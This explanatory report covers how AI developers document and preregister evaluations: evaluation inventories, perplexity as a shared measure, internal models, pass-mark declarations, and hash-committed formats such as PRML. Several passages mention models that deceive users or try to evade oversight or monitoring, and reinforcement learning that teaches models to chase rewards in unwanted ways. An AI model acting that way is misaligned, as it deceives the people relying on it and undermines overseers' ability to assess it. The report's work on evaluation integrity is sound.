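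Staff are unlikely to keep a list like this up to date by hand. Reuel and colleagues observe that new forms duplicate work developers already do for their model reports, and that developers have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. The harness could instead add a numbered line whenever a run starts. The list would then include abandoned runs, and deleting a line would leave a gap in the numbering. This would make omissions harder, but a developer could still run a test outside the logged system.

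### Which results to publish

After listing all its evaluations, a developer still has to decide which results to publish in full. Four possible rules compare roughly as follows.

| Rule: publish | Cost | Room for gaming | Comparability between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every evaluation | High | Low, if the inventory is complete | Low, since developers run different tests |
| Evaluations behind a deployment decision | Moderate | High, since the developer says which tests it relied on | Low |
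| Dangerous-capability tests | Moderate | Moderate, since the developer interprets "dangerous" | Moderate |
| A common set for all developers | Low once the set exists | Moderate, since developers can train for the set | High |

Singh and colleagues want Arena to follow the first rule. This would take little work, because Arena already calculates every score in the same way. But a developer with thousands of internal results would have to check each one for trade secrets and dangerous details before publishing it, and few readers would read them all. The rule might also discourage testing, because a developer that has to publish every bad result has a reason to avoid tests that might produce one.

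Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should help people prepare for later models as well as inform the current deployment decision. Even if today's model is harmless, testing its safeguards helps show whether they would work on a more dangerous successor. The reasoning for publishing only the tests behind a deployment decision starts instead from the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. On this view, which Bowen and colleagues reject, one convincing argument is enough, so a developer can stop testing after showing either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards reliably block requests to use it.

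This rule has a more immediate problem when the developer has already run both tests. The developer in the invented example could say it based its decision on the 31% result and leave out the 44% result as irrelevant. The rule works only if it covers every test relevant to the decision, whatever its result.

Publishing only dangerous-capability tests would match current laws' focus on severe risks, but it would give readers little information about whether a model deceives its users or tries to avoid oversight, since these are tendencies and not abilities. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that capability tests alone may reveal little about the risk from deceptive models.

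A common set of evaluations would help most with comparisons. Developers currently choose their own tests, and outsiders rarely repeat them. But a shared benchmark becomes less informative once developers train their models to do well on it, and a fixed set can't cover risks specific to one model.

Developers could reasonably combine these rules by publishing the whole inventory, giving full results for every test that bears on a public claim or a deployment decision, and adding a small common set of tests. Publishing the inventory would deter selective reporting with modest effort, and the common set would allow comparisons. Someone would still need to decide which results are important enough to count as bearing on a claim, and who should receive the dangerous details.

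### Perplexity as a shared measure

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether a single number could serve as a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of *T* tokens, the tester calculates the average loss

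*L* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log p(token *t* | earlier tokens)

and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, if the logarithms are natural. Lower values mean better predictions. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back several years. GPT-3.5's was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*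 (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it.

OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They complained that they had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They recommended using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

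Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan mainly objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for solving problems and completing tasks. Pachocki had conceded a similar point.

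Kaplan compared the losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
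| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models also had nearly equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unwanted ways. Kaplan prefers a mix of measures that includes capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based inside the companies.

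These objections apply more strongly to using perplexity as a limit than to including it in a common set. A developer already has the number and can publish it without revealing anything useful to an attacker, though OpenAI acknowledged that publishing it helps competitors. The harder problem is comparing scores across developers. OpenAI measured its losses on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Testers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also need a shared text that no developer had used in training.

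### Models used only inside a company

Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model from November too.

Leaving out internal models can change readers' conclusions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. That argument doesn't hold once the internal models are included. Anthropic also had METR's analysis of possible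 bottlenecks redacted, so readers can't fully assess how long the acceleration might last.

Training compute is an unreliable way to decide which models belong in an inventory. 凤凰网 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations per training run, the threshold in the American state laws. A rule based on measured capability, or on what the company uses a model for, would be less likely to miss frontier models that fall below that threshold.

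Release is also an unreliable trigger for updating the inventory, as the state laws' transparency reports show. A developer could instead update it on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, and list each internal model under a code name with the date its staff started using it. The developer could mark results as withheld where publishing them would help competitors or attackers, but outsiders would still know that the model existed and which tests the developer had run on it.

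## Declaring the test plan and pass mark before the results

A complete inventory shows which tests a developer ran, but not whether the developer chose its pass mark before or after seeing the scores. In a declaration, the equivalent of preregistration in science, the developer fixes the test plan and the decision rule in advance. Neither the EU Code nor the American state laws require one.

### Writing the declaration

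The developer in the invented example writes its declaration before it runs the 200 cybersecurity tasks. The entries, all invented, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the model below the level of cyberattack capability at which the safety policy requires stronger safeguards? |
| Model version | The exact checkpoint planned for release, with safeguards off |
| Tasks | All 200 tasks in version 1.0 of the set, plus 40 separate practice tasks for developing prompts and tools |
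| Elicitation budget | At least 100 hours of staff time on the practice tasks; ten attempts at each of the 200 tasks |
| Metric | The share of the 200 tasks that the model solves at least once, as checked by the harness |
| Number of runs | One complete run |
| Exclusions | None after the run starts; staff check beforehand that every task can be solved; the harness retries refused attempts up to three times |
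| Stopping rule | The run ends after all 200 tasks; if the software fails, staff restart the run and keep the partial results |
| Decision rule | The claim stands only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the score is below 50% |
| Deviations | Staff list every change with its date, its reason and any results they had already seen |

Each entry removes a choice that the developer could otherwise make after seeing the score. The model entry, for instance, needs more than a product name. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template in which the tester records the exact version of the model, its settings, the limits on its computing budget and the full text of every prompt. The full text is needed because small changes in wording or formatting can change what a model does. If the tester reaches the model over the internet, they also record the date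 of access, because a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

The elicitation entry sets a minimum level of effort because this developer wants a low score and would benefit from trying less hard than it could. It needs no maximum, since extra effort on the practice tasks can only make the developer's claim harder to support.

The developer may be similarly tempted when deciding how to handle refusals. Vaccaro notes that testers can drop them, retry them or count them as a separate category, and that the choice can substantially change the result. Counting every refusal as a failed attempt would help the developer here by lowering the score, so the declaration commits the developer to retrying them.

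The stopping rule matters because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. If the model could really solve half of all tasks of this kind, it would still pass under the declared rule about 3% of the time. If the developer could draw up to five fresh sets of 200 tasks and stop at the first pass, that chance would rise to about 13%.

### Calculating whether the claim passes

The 95% interval in the decision rule allows for luck in which tasks the set happens to contain. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, a common formula is

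*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In the run with safeguards off and full elicitation, the model solves 88 of the 200 tasks, so *p* is 0.44:

0.44 ± 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56/200) ≈ 0.44 ± 0.069

The interval runs from about 37.1% to 50.9%. Its upper end is above 50%, so the claim fails. It would have passed under a rule based on the score alone, because 44% is below 50%. For the claim to pass under the declared rule, the model could have solved at most 86 tasks, but it solved 88.

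Dangerous models have very different chances of passing under the two rules. The table gives the approximate chance that a model passes under each rule, depending on the share of all similar tasks it could really solve.

| Model's true success rate | Passes if the interval is below 50% | Passes if the score is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 99% | over 99% |
| 40% | 83% | over 99% |
| 44% | 42% | 95% |
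| 50% | 3% | 47% |
| 55% | under 0.1% | 7% |

A model exactly at the limit would pass the score rule almost half the time. The interval rule would fail it nearly every time, but would also fail about one in six models whose true rate is only 40%. A larger test would fail fewer of these models. With the same 44% score, the claim would have passed if the set had contained at least 263 tasks. The developer can calculate before the test whether 200 tasks are enough to answer its question. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If 20 of them involve the same program, a model that understands the program may solve them all, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

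The term "95% interval" is also ambiguous. The developer cares only about the upper end, so it could argue for a one-sided 95% limit, which uses 1.645 instead of 1.96. The upper limit is then 49.8% and the claim passes. Statisticians use both versions, so a developer that had already seen the 44% could choose the one that passes and defend it in good faith. The declaration should therefore include the formula.

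The declaration should also specify which run counts, because a developer that could choose between the runs after seeing the results would pass easily. In the run with safeguards on, the model solved 31% of the tasks, and the upper end of the interval for that result is about 37.4%.

If the result fails the rule, the developer can't make its claim on this evidence, though the failure doesn't prove that the model has reached the level of concern. The developer could add the stronger safeguards, or declare a larger test and publish both results.

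The 50% limit could be too lenient even if the developer set it a month ahead, so the declaration should explain why a model at the level of concern would be expected to solve at least half of these tasks.

### PREP-Eval and government guidance

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a fuller process with six phases. The evaluator preregisters the plan at the end of the third. One of the protocol's six use cases is red-teaming GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, by searching for prompts that often lead it to make false statements. The right-hand column of the table illustrates what each phase could involve in such a test.

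| Phase | What the evaluator does | Possible step when red-teaming GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose and success criteria, including the acceptable uncertainty; lists resources and risks | Define a false statement and how often a prompt must produce one to count |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compares methods, justifies a choice and specifies the analysis | Decide whether people, software or both will write the prompts |
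| 3. Project plan | Sets out a timeline and resources, invites comments and files the plan in a time-stamped repository | File the plan before collecting GPT-3's answers |
| 4. Data collection | Runs pilots, documents any changes, then collects the full data | Check on a few answers that graders agree about what is false |
| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and tests its assumptions | Calculate each prompt's rate of false statements, with its uncertainty |
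| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions, explains deviations and completes the registration | Report any change to the prompts or grading rules, with the reason |

Carro and colleagues describe the preregistered plan in PREP-Eval as "not carved in stone". Evaluators can return to an earlier phase, and in phase 5 they may adjust the analysis after a first look at the data. This flexibility suits a team that is still learning how a model behaves, but it is risky for a pass mark, because the first look at the data is also when a developer learns that its claim may not hold. A developer using PREP-Eval for a safety claim could rule out later changes to the decision rule, or report the result under both the original and revised rules.

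NIST's voluntary guide AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, is at an earlier stage. NIST took comments on it until 31 March. It appears to be the latest version, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still links to it in its own later guide. According to a funding application on Manifund, a site for funding projects, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. On 24 November, NIST requested comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where uplift means how much a system improves what people can do.

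In a guide that builds on AI 800-2, the International Network tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and to define precisely what they are measuring. The definition limits what they can claim later. If the developer in the invented example defines its target as finding and exploiting flaws in single programs, it can't use a low score to claim that the model is unable to break into a company's whole network. But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it without setting a pass mark. PREP-Eval comes closer to a full declaration because evaluators set success criteria in the first phase and file them with the plan.

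### What happened in medicine

Medicine has far more experience with registration than AI does. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries, according to Vaccaro. Carro and colleagues point out that most jurisdictions require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan, and get approval for them, before the trial begins.

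In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

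One likely explanation is that the earlier researchers could look at several outcomes and then decide which to call the main one. Registration took that choice away. But this was a comparison of two periods, not an experiment, and other things changed between them, such as improvements in ordinary treatment for heart disease, which made it harder for a new drug to show an additional benefit. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry funding made no difference to the chance of a positive result. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

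Registration also fails if nobody compares the plan with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. It found discrepancies serious enough to need a correction in 58 of them (87%). On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring that they were new. The team sent the journals 58 letters about the discrepancies, and the journals published 23.

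These researchers had registered their plans and still departed from them, in journals with editors and reviewers, which a developer publishing its own model report doesn't have. But the COMPare team could find the switched outcomes only because the plans existed. A declaration lets outsiders compare the reported results with the plan, but someone still has to do it, and it is much easier if the developer lists its deviations.

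Psychology adopted preregistration later, after a large project repeated published studies. According to Vaccaro, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant findings, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large. Preregistered studies in these fields tend to report smaller effects and more null results, though some of that difference may come from which researchers choose to preregister.

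### Evidence from experiments with AI

Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents need preregistration even more than experiments with people. Psychologists can analyse a study in many ways, but recruiting participants is slow and expensive, which limits how often they can try again. Conventional benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. A researcher can rerun an experiment with AI agents in seconds for pennies, and can vary the prompt, model, settings, number of retries and scoring method.

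Vaccaro demonstrated the problem using anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. A simulation tested language models for this bias under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could choose three models from different companies that all show the human bias and present them as a robustness check, although most of the other combinations give a different result.

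The experiments in Vaccaro's paper study behaviour, such as how models bargain or respond to moral dilemmas. Testers have slightly less flexibility when they measure a model's hacking ability, because an exploit either works or doesn't. But they still choose the tools, prompts, time limits and number of attempts.

Ordinary preregistration is also less effective when tests are easy to rerun. A researcher can run a test on an existing model, find a setup that gives the desired result, and then register that setup as if it were new. Adjusting an analysis until it produces a statistically significant result is called p-hacking. To reduce it, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the study for a model that has not been released yet. The researcher develops the method on current models, files the plan with a rule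 for which future models are eligible, and runs the study on the first eligible model released.

The team tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models had to say whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 was written by a person or AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so any setup that labelled at least 3% of them as AI counted as a successful hack. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about 50% of pairs, so any setup that chose it in at least 53% counted as a successful hack. The team tried 11 setups on 20 models from four companies.

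| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks with a later model to test | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next eligible model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval for that share | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11–13% of the human-written reviews as AI-written when researchers sent them in batches of ten. The next models to give valid answers under the same setups labelled none of them as AI-written.

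Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven setups that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks when the simulated researcher registered the most promising setup. It stopped at least 50% when all the models came from one company, although some of those groups were small. When the team added real effects to the food data, the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

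The food-diary task provides little evidence about whether deliberate tuning carries over to new models. A model that chose between the days at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of lucky results would disappear on a repeat, close to the measured 72.7%. The protocol does filter out luck, which is useful. The peer-review task provides better evidence about tuning, because the batch effect was large and consistent in one model and absent in the next.

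The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days, which is acceptable for most academic research. A developer needs results for the model it is about to release, not the next one, so it can't use the protocol in this form. It can still apply the same principle by filing its declaration while the model is in training, before there is a finished checkpoint to try the test on. But prompts developed on an older model may not suit a newer one and could make it look less capable than it is, so the declaration would need to allow new elicitation work once the model is ready.

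### Pass marks in published assessments

There is little data on how often evaluators publish a decision rule. The developer of PRML, a tool for committing to test criteria in advance, published one count in a funding application on Manifund. It covers the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme in Singapore that asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The developer read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and concluded that a reader could recover the decision rule in 3 of them. Only one case study included an explicit numerical threshold.

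The count needs an independent check because the developer wants funding for a tool that addresses this problem and apparently did the reading alone. The result for each document is public, so others can check it. The count also measures only whether participants published a rule, not when they chose one. An assurance firm told the developer that its own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, and other firms may do the same in private. Their clients would then have some protection against pass marks that change after testing, but a reader of the published case study wouldn't know the criteria had been fixed in advance.

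Advance plans appear to be even rarer in published benchmark data. According to the same application, the Evaluation Cards project checked its preregistration field across 635 benchmarks and found no entries.

### Objections to declaring in advance

Many evaluators object that elicitation is exploratory. Staff discover what a model can do by trying prompts and tools, so if the plan fixed every detail at the start, they would probably underestimate the model. For a test of dangerous capabilities, that would be worse than having no plan.

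A two-stage declaration can deal with most of this. Jessica Hullman's *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a two-part form for machine learning research. Researchers fill in the first part, which covers the problem, data, metrics and baselines, before training. They fill in the second part, which covers the method and training details, after training and validation but before opening the test data. The developer in the invented example could likewise fix its question, tasks, metric and decision rule first. Its staff could then explore freely on the 40 practice tasks, and freeze the prompts and tools before starting on the 200.

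Researchers should also disclose how much exploring they did. Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many versions of the prompt they tried, because someone who tried fifteen may have kept the one that gave the expected answer. The International Network recommends documenting each round of changes, the reasons for them and their effect on the results.

Hullman and colleagues observed six PhD students using the two-part form while building models to predict depression in teenagers from survey data. They then asked the students what else they would have tried if the test score had been disappointing. Three students described steps, such as adjusting the model and running it on the test data again, that would probably have made the score unreliable unless fully reported. The researchers had just explained the purpose of preregistration to them. Keeping the test tasks away from the people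 who do the elicitation would be safer than relying on a form.

Plans also go out of date. A developer may replace the checkpoint a week before release, or discover that some tasks are broken. It can plan for many such events. Thomas and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to do if a model gives too many unusable answers, or if a company launches a new family of models. The developer has to report a deviation for any change it did not foresee.

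The PRML developer's funding application originally gave the project until 1 December 2026 to get its tool adopted in outside software, or else stop seeking money for further development. The developer later moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and added other ways to meet the test. The page now carries a dated correction giving the old terms, the new ones and the reason for the delay, so readers can see that the test became easier to pass and judge the project accordingly. A developer that replaced 50% with 55% in its declaration should give readers the same information.

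Researchers also disagree about how much preregistration is worth. All but one of Hullman's six students saw some value in it, but they had different ideas about how it helped. One thought that earlier exploratory work on the behaviour of language models would have been hard to preregister. Hullman cautiously supports the practice but warns against treating it as a guarantee of good science. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) extends the warning to AI tools that screen papers for signs of credibility such as preregistration. Hullman argues that using these signs as necessary and sufficient tests of quality would hold back science. A regulator could make a similar mistake by accepting any evaluation that came with a declaration, even a weak test with a generous pass mark.

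The wider field has made some progress towards agreeing on evaluation practices. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* describes Evals-Consensus, an initiative that has consulted people in government, universities and industry using the Delphi method. In this method, experts typically answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. In June the initiative launched its first guidance, which recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, according to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*. Agreeing on general documentation practices is a weaker commitment than agreeing to publish a pass mark before a test.

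A different problem, raised by one of Hullman's students, is that people could lie about not having already run the experiment. Hullman concedes that preregistration is "still an honor system". Hashes and timestamps can prove that a document existed on a certain date, but not that the developer hadn't already run the test in secret. Filing the declaration before the model finishes training makes secret testing much harder, because there is no final version to test yet.

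## Proving that the declaration came before the results

A date at the top of a declaration doesn't prove that the developer chose its pass mark before seeing the scores, because the developer could have typed the date afterwards. One solution is a hash commitment, in which the developer publishes a short digital fingerprint of the declaration before the test and the declaration itself afterwards. Anyone can then check that the two match.

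### How a hash commitment works

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and no publicly known method can find two different files that share one. Even a small edit changes the hash completely. In Falsify's demonstration of its command-line tool for such commitments, the file's hash begins 9cb2a71b when the pass mark is 0.85 and 77559d46 when the mark is lowered to 0.80.

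The developer in the invented example would take five steps:

1. Write the declaration in one exact form, down to the last byte.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of that file.
3. Send the hash to an independent timestamp authority, a public log or both, and keep the receipt.
4. Run the 200 cybersecurity tasks.
5. Publish the declaration and the receipt with the results, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the receipt.

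Only the hash leaves the company in step 3, so the authority never sees the plan. If the developer changes the 50% limit to 55% after the test, the published declaration will no longer match the receipt.

### Timestamps and public logs

Many timestamp authorities follow the internet standard RFC 3161. The authority adds the current time to the hash, signs both with its private key and returns the result. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but they have to trust that the authority didn't backdate the timestamp. *Proof of Process* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which writes internet standards, notes that such timestamps prove a document existed but not how it evolved. A timestamp therefore can't show how many earlier drafts had a different pass mark.

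A public append-only log depends less on one organisation's word. An example is Rekor, which belongs to the software-signing project Sigstore. It keeps a permanent record of signed entries and lets anyone request a proof that a particular entry is included. Logs of this type typically hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains, called the root. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄,

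root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

where H(x, y) is the hash of x and y joined together. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The reader combines them with h₃ and checks that the result equals the root the operator has signed. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Falsify's sample receipt points to entry 76,716,892 in a Rekor log, and a log of that size needs at most 27 hashes per proof.

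Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root, and anyone who had saved an earlier root could detect the change. But a dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to the developer and another to everyone else. Sigsum (2022), a different log design, deals with this by having several independent witnesses co-sign the log. Users then have to trust the operator only to be available when they add an entry.

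General standards for such logs already exist. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes RFC 9943, which covers append-only logs of signed statements, and RFC 9942, which covers portable receipts. Both let users decide what the statements contain, so AI evaluators would still have to agree on a format for declarations.

### Why the exact bytes matter

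People read "0.5" and "0.50" as the same pass mark, but a computer stores them as different bytes, which have different hashes. Even changing the invisible characters at the ends of lines changes the hash. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the original file and publishing it unchanged. The problem is harder to avoid if several programs have to rebuild the declaration from its fields, because they all need to follow one canonical form, which permits only one way of writing each value.

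PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a small open format, first drafted in 2026, that defines such a form for evaluation criteria. Its developer, Cüneyt Öztürk, also makes Falsify. Software that passes PRML files on must not re-encode them or change their line endings, according to the format's entry in the register of file types kept by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA, 2026).

Öztürk found out how difficult this is by writing a second PRML program in JavaScript after the first one in Python. According to *I implemented PRML in two languages*, the two programs initially disagreed in three places:

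- Python wrote a pass mark of 1.0 as "1.0", and JavaScript wrote it as "1".
- Python wrote the symbol "==" without quotation marks, and JavaScript added them.
- JavaScript can't store very large whole numbers exactly, so it changed the last digits of the largest permitted random seed from 551615 to 552000.

Any of these faults would have made the check report tampering by someone who had changed nothing. Öztürk fixed them but was still publishing corrections to the first version of the format in November 2026.

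### PRML's fields and verdicts

PRML has nine required fields. The right-hand column shows how the developer in the invented example might fill them in.

| Field | What it contains | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| version | The version of PRML | prml/0.1 |
| claim_id | A unique identifier for the claim | A long string of letters and digits |
| created_at | The time of writing, according to the author | 11 January 2027, 09:00 |
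| metric | What the tester measures | Upper end of the 95% interval for the share of tasks solved |
| comparator | How the result must compare with the pass mark | < |
| threshold | The pass mark | 0.5 |
| dataset | The name and hash of the test data | The 200 tasks, version 1.0 |
| seed | The number that fixes random choices in the run | 42 |
| producer | Who makes the claim | The developer |

sk8ordie84's early introduction to the format, *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, counts eight fields, but its sample file contains these nine.

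The required fields leave out the elicitation budget, the number of attempts, the exclusions and the stopping rule, all of which belong in a good declaration. The model's identity is optional. A developer that filled in only the required fields could test a weaker version of its model, or stop after one attempt per task, without breaking the commitment. Developers would do better to hash the full declaration as well, which takes the same five steps.

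After the test, the user enters the score and the program returns one of three main verdicts. PASS means the file is unchanged and the score meets the pass mark, while FAIL means the file is unchanged but the score misses the mark. TAMPERED means the file no longer matches its hash. In Falsify's demonstration, a score of 0.934 passes the original mark of 0.85. When someone lowers the mark to 0.80, the verdict becomes TAMPERED, even though 0.934 is above both marks.

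The program does not measure the score, so a user who types in a false one can get a PASS. As sk8ordie84 explains, anyone with the manifest, the test data and the model can repeat the test and check the verdict. When the model is closed and the tasks are private, outsiders can usually check only that the declaration hasn't changed.

PRML also allows honest changes to a declaration. The user creates a new file that contains the hash of the old one. A developer that raised its limit from 50% to 55% would have both files in a dated chain, and readers could see whether the change came before or after the run.

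Falsify's own example is a test of SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-written text. The project timestamped six pass marks on 11 October 2026, before the main run. It later reported 12 outcomes, 8 of which met their marks. Readers can see the four failures and check that nobody relaxed the marks afterwards.

PRML is still essentially a one-person project. Öztürk wrote all four existing programs, in Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust. They agree on 21 shared test files, but Öztürk acknowledges in a second funding application on Manifund that they are still one person's work. In the application, Öztürk requests $6,000 for outside reviewers to try to break the system, for example by making two programs produce different bytes from the same criteria.

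Few people seem to use the format. *Lock #2* (sk8ordie84, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Öztürk used PRML to commit publicly to attracting at least three independent contributors in two weeks, and got none. The public registry had two organisations or people making claims, though a bug had made it appear to have eight. IANA has since registered the file type, and the UK's AI Security Institute lists an adapter for its testing framework, Inspect, but neither is evidence of use. According to the first application on Manifund, no paid pilot had been completed as of August. Developers don't need PRML to make a hash commitment, since ordinary software can hash a file and any timestamp authority can date it.

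### Running the test first

A developer could run the 200 tasks on Monday and find that the upper end of the interval is 50.9%. It could then commit to a limit of 55% on Tuesday and publish the result with a genuine receipt on Friday. The receipt shows only that the declaration existed by Tuesday, not that it came before the run. Falsify prints a warning about this whenever it verifies a receipt.

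The developer therefore also needs evidence that ties the run to the declaration. It could start by putting the declaration's hash in the run's log. The Inspect adapter, *falsify-inspect*, checks a finished log against the declared hash. A match connects the two documents but doesn't show which came first, because a dishonest developer could write or edit the log later.

Public randomness can help show that the declaration came first. Some organisations run beacons that publish a new random number at regular intervals. A small project called nocherry selects items using the first beacon number published after a commitment, so whoever made the commitment can't know the selection in advance. An evaluator could similarly declare that the run's random seed will be the first beacon number published after the declaration. A run that actually used this seed must have started after the declaration.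 PRML requires a specific seed in advance, so this rule would have to go in the fuller declaration.

However, the beacon dates only the published run and can't rule out that the developer ran the same tasks privately the week before with a different seed. If repeat runs differ by only about two percentage points, that private run would have given the developer almost all the information it needed to choose a convenient pass mark.

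Readers can rule out an earlier run only if someone other than the developer controls something the test needs. An auditor could write the 200 tasks, for example, and hand them over only after the developer has filed its declaration. Otherwise, readers have to rely on the developer's word. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that the makers of AI systems sign their claims about them, which ties the author's identity to the contents. A named manager could sign a statement that nobody ran the tasks before the declaration, and would be responsible if it was false.

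Signed evidence must also come from the right run. Tiltack and colleagues built a system of signed statements to compare with their own protocol, found that it didn't properly check whether the evidence came from the required run, and added a rule to fix this. In an evaluation, someone could exploit the same gap by submitting a genuine log from an easier run, so the declaration should give the planned run an identifier that must also appear in the log.

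In August 2026, Öztürk described the lack of a link between a commitment and a run as PRML's main technical gap. By early November, Falsify had a "linkage" command with steps for starting, finishing and verifying a run. A command like this can document only the runs that a developer chooses to record.

### Committing to several pass marks

A developer could also timestamp several declarations before the test and publish only the one that suits the result. Suppose it writes five declarations that are identical except for their limits of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, and timestamps all five hashes. After the run, the upper end of the interval is 50.9%. The developer publishes the declaration with the 55% limit, the strictest one that its model passes, and never mentions the others. The receipt is valid and the date is correct, but neither reveals that the other four declarations exist.

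This makes the test much easier to pass. Because the 60% limit is so lenient, a model that would solve half of all tasks of this kind has about an 82% chance of passing, up from about 3% under the 50% limit alone.

IANA's entry for PRML lists selective publication among the things the format can't prevent, and the documentation for falsify-inspect calls it a question of conduct. IANA's entry names remedies, including an append-only registry that receives declarations before the run, and sequential identifiers that make omissions visible. PRML's identifiers aren't consecutive, so a missing declaration leaves no gap.

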